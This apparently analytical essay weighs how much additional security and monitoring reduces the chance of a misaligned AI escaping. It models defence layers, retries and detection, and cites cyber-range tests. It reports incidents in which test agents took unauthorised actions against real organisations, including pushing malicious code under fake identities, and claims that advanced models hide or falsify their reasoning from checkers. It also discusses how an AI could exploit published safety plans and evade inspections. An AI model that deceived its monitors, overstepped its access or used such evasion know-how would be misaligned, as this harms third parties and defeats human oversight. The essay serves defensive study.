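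Jordan objected that this reasoning implies investors won't pay for advanced AI while governments can steal it, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. The evidence against this reasoning has since grown. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, when the leading companies were still at about level 3. Perhaps investors expect stolen copies to take few customers, since a thief would need many chips to serve them and the model would soon be out of date. Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights, by training their own model on its answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, examines the use of this technique, called distillation, against American companies. Better protection for weights would therefore not secure all of a model's value.

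Weak security can also encourage racing. As *AI companies aren't planning to secure* points out, a developer that spends long on safety risks losing its lead if rivals can steal its best model immediately and use it to speed up their own research. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up. A theft on the first day could wipe out most of that lead.

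A company might use a secure lead to race further ahead rather than to slow down. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, though Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a little time. On balance, this seems a weak reason not to improve security, because investment is already huge and the leaders have little protection against states. The argument would matter more if one company or country came close to having a model that nobody else could steal or copy.

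### Thieves and spies

Security also helps to stop criminals and hostile governments from stealing models. Someone who thinks that no defence would work against a superintelligence should still count this benefit.

Suppose three quarters of the benefit of the first security grant in the table comes from stopping a hostile AI, and a sceptic enters zero for that part. The grant is then worth 0.2 points instead of 0.8. The foundation should still make it, but after four grants to alignment instead of two.

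The leading companies could make their security much better. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that places both companies at or just below level 3. Attackers with far fewer resources than a state have also gained access. In April, unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic began its limited release. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that three researchers from a small Indian firm broke into OpenAI in September.

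The effect of the next grant is harder to estimate. Fixing careless mistakes is cheap and keeps out many attackers. Keeping out a determined state is much harder, and *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* says that level 5 security could take five years of research and probably needs government help. Much of the benefit might come only near the end of that work, because a state can attack whichever point is weakest.

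Protection against thieves also overlaps only partly with protection against the AI. *AI security has finally become an AI safety concern* raises the concern that companies now think mainly about people who might steal or misuse their models, and too little about weaknesses in the AI systems themselves. Checking visitors at the door won't stop a model that already runs on the company's computers. Some measures work against both. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network and allows only approved programs to run, which would hinder both a spy copying the weights and a model trying to send itself out.

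### People who can't easily switch

Money can move from security to alignment more easily than people can. Guest and colleagues note that alignment research often requires expertise in machine learning, which someone who has spent twenty years defending networks may not have. Suppose this person would achieve five times as much in security as in alignment. Even if alignment work is worth two and a half times as much, as in the first row of the table, they would do twice as much good by staying in security.

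Security specialists might not work on alignment anyway. If they would otherwise protect a bank, their move to an AI company takes nothing away from alignment research. This argument is much less useful to a student who hasn't chosen a field, or to a foundation deciding what to fund.

### Whether the danger will come anyway

In 2026, someone who works on AI security but disapproves of the AI development it protects defended the work by comparing it to a needle exchange. In the early 1990s, activists in Philadelphia gave clean needles to drug users to slow the spread of AIDS. Police arrested many of the activists, and critics accused them of condoning drug use. The activists thought people would inject drugs anyway, so it was better that they did it safely. The security worker similarly argued that AI companies will use AI to build ever more capable AI whether or not security engineers approve,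 so the work might as well be secure.

A reader asked whether AI companies would carry on if nobody helped to secure them. They might put most of their resources into the dangerous work because they expect others to make it safer. The companies also impose the risk on everyone, whereas drug users bear much of it themselves, so other people have more reason to try to stop the companies.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% without the engineers' help and 8% with it, and that refusing to help stops the development with probability q. Refusal leaves a risk of (1 − q) × 10%, which is lower than 8% only if q is above 20%. If one engineer provides a thousandth of the total benefit, that engineer's refusal would need only a 0.02% chance of stopping the development.

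OpenAI and Anthropic kept building more capable models in 2026 with security that governments could probably defeat, so poor protection alone evidently doesn't stop them. Engineers would have a better chance of changing the companies' plans if they refused security work together, and named the conditions on which they would return, than if they left one at a time. But a joint refusal would also leave the models far less protected if the companies went ahead anyway.

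## How much a further defence still changes the outcome

Engineers deciding whether to help secure an AI company need to know how much difference their work would make. The marginal value of a new defence is how much it lowers an attacker's chance of success, given the defences already in place.

### One more layer

If an AI must get through three layers of defence to reach the internet, and has the same independent chance, q, of getting through each, it gets through all three with probability q³. A fourth such layer lowers that to q⁴.

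| Chance of passing each layer | Success against three layers | Success against four | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25 |
| 75% | 42.2% | 31.6% | 10.5 |
| 90% | 72.9% | 65.6% | 7.3 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 96.1% | 0.97 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 0.1 |

A further defence can still be worth adding in the last two rows, where the case for giving up looks strongest. Against an AI that passes each layer 99% of the time, defenders would need 69 layers to bring its chance of success below half. But if its success would kill everyone, the fourth layer alone saves about 78 million of the people now alive, in expectation. That is nearly ten times as many as the $1 billion programme in the earlier example saves.

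The fourth layer makes the most difference against an AI that passes each layer 75% of the time, because a much weaker AI seldom reaches it and a much stronger one usually gets through it. As in porby's argument about secrecy, the defence helps most within a certain range of capability. That range is fairly wide here, since the layer helps more against an AI that passes each layer 90% of the time than against one that passes 50% of the time. These figures don't show how long a real AI would stay in that range.

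The new layer could also be stronger than the old ones. One that stopped the AI half the time would cut its chance of success from 97.0% to 48.5%. The argument that further security work is futile therefore depends on nobody being able to build such a layer.

### Layers that share a weakness

A fourth layer of defence adds nothing if a single flaw defeats all four. A security engineer on LessWrong made this point about protections that rely on the same few components.

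In most real cases, the layers of defence fail partly independently and partly together. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the AI knows a trick that defeats every layer, and that otherwise it has an independent 50% chance of getting past each one. It then beats three layers 21% of the time and four layers 16% of the time. Ten layers reduce its chance of success to 10.1%, and no number of layers can reduce it below 10%. Once there are ten layers, looking for the trick is worth far more than building an eleventh.

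Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much shared failures can raise the combined risk. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases when their failures are independent, but 10% of the time when their failures always coincide. Even a 1% chance of a shared failure would make the combined risk about 100 million times as high as it would be if the failures were independent.

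One paper compares seven alignment techniques with seven conditions that might make a technique fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train models: rewarding answers that people rate highly, rewarding answers that another AI rates highly, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including extreme or sudden growth in capability and a model that pretends to share its makers' goals.

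Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge, which may expose a model that is pretending. Representation engineering detects and alters patterns in a model's internal activity. A pretending model might evade representation engineering, but the technique may still work under most of the conditions in which debate fails. The only condition that threatens both is that a model may behave well in training but dangerously in new situations.

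Dung and Mai advise preferring techniques that fail in different ways. Their analysis concerns training methods, but the advice also applies to security. They call the analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about the techniques, not on experiments. Suppose a defence lets through 20% of attacks. If defenders add a second one that on its own lets through 10% of attacks, all of which also beat the first, then 10% of attacks still succeed. If they instead add one that is weaker on its own, letting through 30% of attacks, but fails independently of the first, only 6% succeed.

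### Retries and detection

We have assumed so far that the attacker gets only one try. But an AI that fails may be able to try again, and then the chance that somebody notices the failed attempt matters as much as the strength of the barrier.

Let the AI have a 1% chance of success on each try and a separate 5% chance that defenders catch it and stop it for good. If neither happens, it tries again from the same position. Its overall chance W therefore satisfies

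W = 0.01 + 0.94W,

which gives W = 0.01/0.06, or one in six. In general, the attacker's overall chance is its chance of success on each try divided by the chance that the try settles the matter either way.

| Success on each try | Caught on each try | Eventual success |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | never | almost certain |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 9% |
| 1% | 10% | 9% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 95% |

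If each try has a 1% chance of success, an AI that nobody can catch has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and a 99.3% chance within 500. Halving the chance per try only doubles the average number of tries needed, from 100 to 200. If the AI tries once a minute, that delays it by an average of an hour and forty minutes. If defenders already have some chance of catching the AI, the same change nearly halves its chance of ever succeeding, from 17% to 9%.

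Improving detection helps most when there was none before. Raising the chance of catching the AI from zero to 1% per try cuts its overall chance of success to 50%, while raising it from 5% to 6% cuts that overall chance only from 17% to 14%. A laboratory with strong barriers and nobody watching the alarms should probably hire someone to watch them before it builds another barrier.

The last row of the table supports the futility argument. Greater capability may help an AI both to succeed and to avoid notice. If an AI becomes ten times better at both, its chance of success against the same defences rises from about 17% to 95%.

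"Stopped for good" is also a hard condition to meet. If the developers shut down one run of a model and start another without repairing anything, the attempts continue, so catching an AI helps defenders only if they use what they learn.

### The 32-step attack

Some measurements are now available for this calculation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking full control of it requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt.

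If the steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% success rate would mean the model passed each one about 96.3% of the time. Adding one step of average difficulty would lower its success rate to about 29%. Adding a step that stopped it half the time would instead lower the rate to 15%, about the same effect as adding 18 average steps.

The steps were probably not equally hard. If they had been, the model would have stopped after 18 steps on average, but it reached 22. Ten attempts is a small sample, but this is the result one would expect if a few difficult steps late in the attack stopped most of the attempts. If so, defenders would gain more by identifying those steps and adding another like them than by making every step slightly harder.

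Small improvements are also hard to detect. If the model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Telling 30% from 29% would take tens of thousands of attempts on each version of the network, while telling 30% from 15% would take about 120. Defenders can test a modest layer by itself and calculate what it adds to the rest, but the calculation is reliable only if the layers fail independently.

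Newer models do better. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on industrial controls, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the full 32-step attack.

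A step that stops the model half the time would lower the later version's success rate from 60% to 30%. That is twice the drop it would have caused against the earlier version, so the model's improvement made this step more valuable. The improvement would make an average step less valuable, however, if the model now passed it nearly every time.

All these figures come from a simulation that, AISI notes, has no active defenders or defensive tools and does not penalise a model for setting off alerts. The attacker therefore cannot be caught, however often it retries. A model that succeeds in 30% of attempts would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time. It can also use more computing power on each attempt. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two simulations, reports that progress rises by a similar amount each time the computing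 budget is multiplied by the same factor, and that the researchers saw no plateau.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

AISI then built a much harder test, a network called Zero Energy that imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls, and the designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking.

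GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". The network had taken five months to build.

This is good evidence that the useful range of capability is narrow in practice. Models went from never succeeding to always succeeding in the few months between OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and AISI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. They skipped the middle of the table, where another layer of the same kind would have helped most. AISI notes that the older model might have succeeded with more time or different instructions, in which case the jump was smaller than it looks.

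Raising the attacker's costs would not have helped much. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168. A defence that made the attack ten times as expensive would raise this to $1,680, which even a small criminal group could afford.

The test also had large gaps. The network had automatic protection on its computers, but neither people nor an AI responded to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it worked poorly in the simulation. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so one error removed a whole layer of defence. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore can't show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access on a live network. AISI plans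 to test separately how well models break in from outside and how well they move around once inside.

Detection might have made a great difference. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would give a security team plenty of time to disconnect it if an alarm went off early and someone was available to respond. But GPT-6 Astra had needed 42.6 hours, nearly three times as long. If runs keep getting shorter at this rate, people will soon be too slow to respond, and defenders will have to let software cut off access without human approval.

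In other tests, AI models still fail against some targets. The company Irregular tests models' hacking abilities with challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on between 14% and 17% of each group. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group, called "elite". GPT-6 Astra's success rates on the easy, medium and hard challenges are in the range where a further defence makes a large difference.

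AISI had not published results from a network with active defenders by early December 2026, so the best available evidence about detection comes from real incidents.

### Incidents outside the simulations

AISI also had an incident in July 2026, the month of the break-in at Hugging Face. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which AISI had deliberately given models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval.

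The attempt failed because the person reviewing the code rejected it. AISI's general security monitoring later flagged unusual traffic, and the institute ended every run within an hour. It found no evidence of real harm. Ordinary defences, in this case a careful reviewer and a network alarm, had worked against one of the most capable models.

Pessimists about security can point to the same report. The alarm came on 28 July, three days after the agents' activity began on 25 July. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The retry calculation assumes that each try starts afresh, but here later agents could build on the earlier one's work, and stopping one agent would not have stopped the others.

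Anthropic found that its models had also broken into real organisations during tests, after a mistake left the test machines connected to the internet. The Record reports that none of the three organisations the company first identified had noticed the break-ins, so their chance of catching the intruder seems to have been close to zero.

Anthropic then used AI to look for further cases. The company says a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review by Claude. The review found the four incidents Anthropic already knew of, and no others as severe. A person spending one minute on each transcript would have needed more than 17 years without a break. That speed is an advantage for defenders, although this search came after the harm. Claude was also judging the behaviour of Claude models, so the reviewer might share a blind spot with the model it was reviewing.

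The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems gives a better picture of a defended company. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes how AI agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral, a security start-up, ran the agents under Anthropic's bug bounty programme.

凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Washington Post, gives more of Anthropic's account. After several days of failed attacks on Anthropic's own software, Cathedral turned to commercial tools that Anthropic uses for sales and administration. It reached salary details and internal chats about advanced models through these tools, but not model weights or the code of the AI systems. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access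 the same day.

Strengthening Anthropic's own software further would not have helped stop this attack, because the attackers bypassed it. This supports the security engineer's view that the weakest useful machine matters more than the average one. Still, that strong layer held for days, whatever separated the business systems from the model weights also held, and somebody noticed the attack. However, Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum, so it may not have tried hard to reach the weights, and Anthropic's monitoring caught only part of what it did.

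The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security and broke the programme's rules, while Cathedral says it followed good research practice. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's report for the Post, considered the problem significant and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

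### Finding flaws and fixing them

Repairing software works differently from adding layers of defence, because each unrepaired flaw gives the attacker another way in. For example, a system might have 100 flaws, and an attacker that needs only one of them might have an independent 5% chance of finding each.

| Flaws still open | Attacker's chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% |
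| 50 | 92% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 0 | 0% |

The first 50 repairs lower the attacker's chance of success by 7 percentage points, and the next 40 lower it by 52. This pattern fits the security engineer's claim that defenders must get close to perfection before they gain much. In the earlier example with grants, by contrast, the first $100 million did the most good.

When the attacker is stronger, even more of the benefit of fixing flaws comes from removing the last few. An attacker with a 50% chance of finding each flaw breaks into a system with ten flaws 99.9% of the time, and a system with one flaw half the time. Fixing flaws is then nearly worthless for a large, messy system that will always have dozens of them, but it may be very valuable for a small one, such as the computer that guards a set of model weights, where engineers have some hope of removing the last flaw.

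In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In most of that summer's test incidents, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials.

If attackers still rely on basic mistakes, correcting those mistakes will stop some of them, which is moderately encouraging. But a model that can get in with an exposed password does not need a harder method, so its use of the password is poor evidence of what it could do without one. People may also be undercounting attacks, since the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing. A record number of patches does not show how many flaws remain open.

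### The models that companies have not released

The most pessimistic evidence of 2026 comes from *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), a November Axios article reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates said that recent advances have made these models difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

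Part of the difficulty is detection. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, but the sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the people checking it. If several safeguards depend on reading the same reasoning, a model that learns to disguise it defeats them all. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them, and that many current methods would then largely stop working.

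Some of the insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Accounts from so many sources are hard to dismiss, and they describe the systems that matter most to this dispute. But the report does not give the number of attempts, the defences used or how often each one failed. A model could be called hard to contain if it escaped a carelessly built test environment in one run out of five, or if it escaped the best environment anyone can build in every run. A further defence would help a great deal against the first model and perhaps not at all against the second. Mills also writes that the internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, so even they are not a test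 of security against a superintelligence.

### An attacker far beyond its defenders

Nobody has measured how defences perform against an AI that is far more capable than the defenders. Existing tests become less informative as models approach that point. A model that succeeds in 12 runs out of 12 might have a true success rate of 80% or of 99.9%, and the right decision depends on which. If the network has four equally strong layers of defence, adding a fifth of the same strength would lower the first rate by about 4.3 percentage points and the second by only 0.025.

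AISI had the same problem with its shorter tests. It estimates how long a hacking task, in human expert time, the best models can complete 80% of the time with a limited computing budget. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend and solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

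That trend gives a rough idea of how long a defence might last. If a new defence doubles the work an attack requires, models would catch up in under five months. If it multiplies the work by ten, they would need about 16 months. A laboratory could still make good use of that time, but on these figures it has to keep adding defences to stay as secure as it is now. The estimate applies only to defences that protect by making more work for the attacker. The one-time pad, for instance, does not weaken as models learn to complete longer tasks.

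### Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders

In the calculations above, the attacker improves while the defences stay the same. But defenders have AI too, and if it helped both sides equally, a more capable attacker might gain no advantage.

Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre argued in September 2026, as Martin reports, that attackers currently benefit more from AI because defenders can't yet use it as freely. An attacker whose AI makes a mistake usually loses one attempt, while a hospital whose defensive AI makes a mistake might shut down its own equipment. The hospital therefore has good reason to keep a person in charge, which slows its defence.

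AI can hurt defenders even if it speeds up both sides' search for flaws equally. Suppose attackers need 100 days to find a certain flaw, while defenders need 50 days to find it and another 30 to install the repair everywhere. The defenders finish on day 80, with 20 days to spare. If AI makes both sides ten times faster at finding flaws, the attackers find it on day 10 and the defenders on day 5. Installing the repair still takes 30 days, so the system is open to attack from day 10 to day 35. Searching even faster would save the defenders at most five days. Cutting installation from 30 days to 4 would get the repair in place before the attackers find the flaw, so further effort would help most there.

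Defenders have one advantage in that companies can give them the best models first. Thesis9 describes a programme in which OpenAI offers approved security specialists a version of GPT-6.2 that refuses fewer hacking requests. The Decoder reports that on the 32-step attack, models anyone can download were about seven months behind the leading ones. If that gap lasts, defenders have roughly seven months to find and fix the flaws a new model can exploit before criminals can run a similar model on their own computers.

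This head start helps much less against the new model itself. When a company finishes training its most capable model, nobody has a better one to guard it with. The company can use an older model, which may miss what the new one can hide, or another copy of the new model, which may have the same unintended goals.

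## What is lost when the AI has already read the research

A new model may have learned researchers' security methods before they first test it. Developers train models on much of the public web, where researchers describe which signs of misalignment they look for and what they would do if they found one. In November 2022 Peter S. Park argued that researchers should treat anything likely to end up in the training data as already compromised. He expected companies to train on as much text as they could get, perhaps even private Google Docs.

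In Park's main example, researchers plan to shut an AI down and retrain it if they see a warning he calls Sign X, which might be a pattern in the AI's answers, in its weights or in the changes it makes to its surroundings. A misaligned AI that has read the plan can avoid showing Sign X, and the researchers then won't shut it down. Park thought a published plan could even be worse than none, because a company might be impressed enough to rely on it.

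He was at least 80% confident that publication reduces the value of safety plans, but highly uncertain about how much. Most of the argument that followed was about the size of that reduction.

### Park's answers to his critics

One objection Park anticipated was that a plan that needs secrecy was never a good plan. He agreed that people should look for plans that work whatever the opponent does, but pointed out that some contests have no such plan. A chess player can win with every piece in view, but a rock-paper-scissors player who announces their next move will lose.

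Another objection was that researchers might align the AI on their first attempt and never need to catch it misbehaving. Park thought this unlikely. His alternative, trying one plan after another, works only if researchers notice each failure in time to shut the AI down.

Park took the cost to research more seriously, since he had discovered the field himself by reading about it online. But he thought people overrate the internet's contribution to innovation, and he cited the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb quickly under strict secrecy. That precedent is mixed, because Soviet spies stole the bomb's design anyway. One reader also objected that Park was relying on general productivity statistics when online forums obviously mattered to this field.

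Finally, researchers might already weigh the risks before they post. Park replied that the risks are hard to estimate and that people formed their habits without such an adversary in mind, so even a blunt rule would be an improvement. He suggested using the internet for recruitment and advocacy, and keeping research off it if there was any chance it was sensitive.

A month later, *AI can exploit safety plans posted on the Internet* (Park, 2022) reported that the newly released ChatGPT could list safety plans and ways for an AI to exploit them, and could even suggest how to deceive particular researchers. Park thought this confirmed his prediction. His readers replied that they had never doubted AI would read the plans, but they did doubt that the loss was big enough to justify the drawbacks of secrecy. One added that most safety plans aim to prevent an AI from developing harmful goals, and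 that an AI that wanted to be aligned might benefit from reading them.

### How narrow the dangerous band is

The main objection to Park came from a reader who applied porby's argument against elaborate secrecy to publication. The reader thought that almost any misaligned AI able to do great damage with the plans could also do it without them, so publishing them matters only within a narrow range of capability. Park replied that the range seems narrow only if one assumes a fast takeoff.

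A rough calculation separates two things that determine how long AI would stay in this band. Let m be the factor by which reading the research multiplies an AI's effective capability, and D the time capability takes to double. An AI that has read the research then becomes dangerous earlier than one that hasn't, by

D × log₂(m).

The table compares a takeoff in which capability doubles every day with the 4.7-month doubling time that the UK's AI Security Institute found for hacking tasks.

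| Effect of reading the research | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more capable | 20 days | 3 hours |
| Twice as capable | 4.7 months | 1 day |
| Four times as capable | 9.4 months | 2 days |

In a slow takeoff, a developer might train several models while AI was in the band, and each would have a chance to exploit what it had read. But if the research helps the AI by only 10%, AI is in the band for less than three weeks even at the slower rate, so Park's critics can accept all his claims about takeoff speed and still think secrecy is worth little.

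Nobody has measured how much the research would help an AI, and it probably depends on what the AI reads. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that any AI smart enough to be dangerous can work out for itself that resources are useful. That seems right for general ideas like this one, but less convincing for facts about a particular laboratory. An isolated AI may guess that its developers test for deception, but it can't work out by intelligence alone which of a hundred possible tests they chose.

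The objection also leaves out harm that comes later. A model too weak to do great damage might still hide Sign X well enough that its developers keep the model. If they then use it to help train or examine a more powerful one, the research the weaker model read may still matter after AI has left the band.

### A game of inspections

In a simple example, an AI hands its developers 20 pieces of work and has sabotaged one of them. They have time to inspect five, and an inspection always finds sabotage. If the AI knows which five they will inspect, it sabotages one of the other 15 and they never catch it. If they draw the five at random after receiving the work, they catch it 25% of the time, even if it knows exactly how they make the draw. In general, developers who inspect k of n items at random catch the AI with probability k/n.

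When all the items are equally important, no other method does better against an AI that knows the method. The developers' chances of inspecting each item must add up to k. If some items have a chance above k/n, at least one other must have a chance below k/n, and the AI will sabotage that one.

The developers could instead inspect the same five items every time and keep the list secret. An AI that knew nothing about the list could do no better than choose its target at random, so they would again catch it 25% of the time. But if the list leaked, the AI could avoid those items in every round, whereas a leaked random draw would compromise only one round. If the AI sabotages one item in each of ten rounds, fresh draws have a 94% chance of catching it at least once.

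This partly answers Park's point about rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses every move at random can announce the strategy in advance and lose nothing, because only the next move has to stay secret.

But an AI may be able to hide several signs of misalignment at once. Suppose researchers know of 20 signs and test for five chosen at random, and a misaligned AI shows every sign it doesn't suppress. If it can suppress 15 signs, the researchers catch it 81% of the time. If it can suppress 19, they catch it 25% of the time. If it can suppress all 20, they never catch it, whichever signs they test for.

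An unpublished twenty-first sign would then be very valuable, because the AI might not know to suppress it. Random choice can't replace this secrecy. Park's argument is therefore much stronger for tests that an AI can learn to pass than for inspections of its work.

### Which defences need secrecy

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs addressed this problem in cryptography, writing that a military cipher should not require secrecy and that the enemy should be able to capture it without causing trouble. Engineers now take Kerckhoffs's principle to mean that a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. In the game of inspections, the random draw serves as the key.

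*The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (2025), a paper on what AI developers can learn from computer security, accepts that hiding the design of a well-built system can make it harder to attack. Relying on secrecy is risky, though, because attackers can still find a hidden flaw and the system's owners may feel safer than they are. Publishing the design lets outsiders find the flaw first, but this helps only if someone looks and the owners fix it.

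People who catch fraudsters or spies rely on their targets not knowing what gives them away, despite the principle that "security through obscurity is not security", as one of Park's readers put it. Much of the work of detecting a misaligned AI is more like catching fraudsters or spies than like cryptography.

| Defence | What the AI must not know | What remains once it has read the design |
|---|---|---|
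| A disconnected cable | Nothing | Everything |
| A one-time pad | The key | Everything |
| Random inspections | The next draw | Nearly everything |
| Reading the AI's written reasoning | Ideally, that anyone is reading | Unclear |
| A test for one sign of misalignment | Which sign | Little, if it can suppress the sign |
| A fake password left as a trap | Which password is fake | Some deterrence |

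The fake password shows why people should separate a method from its details. An AI that knows which password is fake will avoid it, but one that knows only that its developers sometimes leave fake passwords may hesitate to use any it finds. Publishing the method could therefore help the defenders.

### Taking the research out of the training data

Nobody can recall research from the web, but a developer can remove it from a model's training data. The best-known experiment on this kind of filtering concerns biology that could help someone make a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their strictest filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final one.

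The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of a test of the dangerous knowledge, and their general abilities were not noticeably worse. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology. The filtering held up for as many as 10,000 steps of this training, whereas attackers can usually undo safeguards added after the main training within several hundred steps.

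But the filtered models could easily use the missing knowledge when somebody supplied it. In an open-book test, they answered well after reading a passage that contained the answer. A model that can search the web can find such passages itself.

The effect of filtering has varied in other experiments. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used it to cut an Anthropic model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's score above chance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports much larger effects from removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. With this method, learning the unwanted subject took 7,000 times as much computing power for models with 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering was more effective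 in larger models.

Anthropic decided not to rely on filtering information about chemical and biological weapons out of its models' training data. Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse there, said that removing only the most specific information had little effect, and that removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful to scientists. He did not rule out filtering papers on how to control AI, because they have few other uses.

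That is a good reason to think safety research would be easier to filter than biology. Chen and colleagues also suggested removing papers that describe effective strategies for deception or sabotage by AI. In a more recent experiment, Kyle O'Brien of Geodesic Research and three colleagues removed texts about ways to subvert oversight and about defences against them. The resulting models knew much less about these subjects but kept their general knowledge of machine learning. However, a model that knows little about misalignment will be less useful to people who want help studying it.

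O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, writes that filtering alone cannot make a model safe once anyone can download it, and worries that his earlier paper, *Deep Ignorance*, painted "a too rosy picture". The paper suggested that a model with a search tool adds little danger, since people can search for themselves. O'Brien now thinks this underestimated AI agents. He knows how to code, but still gets enormous help from the agents that run his experiments day and night.

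A reader also suggested that a clever model might reconstruct what the filter removed. Someone who understands chemistry and physics can work out a lot about explosives without a manual. Filters will probably become less effective as models improve, but this is a bigger problem for general knowledge than for arbitrary facts, such as which five tests a laboratory ran last week.

Filters also have to find every copy. The 2022 commenter who supported porby's hub pointed out that published material is much harder to keep out than material that was always secret, because other pages may copy or discuss it. If 1,000 pages describe a monitoring method and a filter catches 99% of them, the model still trains on ten. Mistakes are also slow to correct. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments on the data used in a model's main training as expensive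 and prone to error, with slow feedback.

Filtering therefore works best together with confinement. A model that has never read about a test, and can't look it up while taking it, has to guess what its examiners want. If it escapes confinement, it can look the test up, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. O'Brien notes that future models will also train on detailed accounts of that incident unless they are filtered out, though he is unsure how much these accounts would help a misaligned model.

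Changing the tests may be easier than removing every description of them, since a description of a different version can mislead an AI, as it did the July agents. A laboratory could publish its old tests, as exam boards publish past papers, and keep the current ones private. People who find software flaws already do something similar. They usually tell the company privately and publish the details after it has had time to fix the flaw.

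### Texts that change how a model behaves

Park worried that an AI would learn tactics from safety research. Reading about misbehaving AI might also make a model more likely to misbehave, even if it has no plan to deceive anyone.

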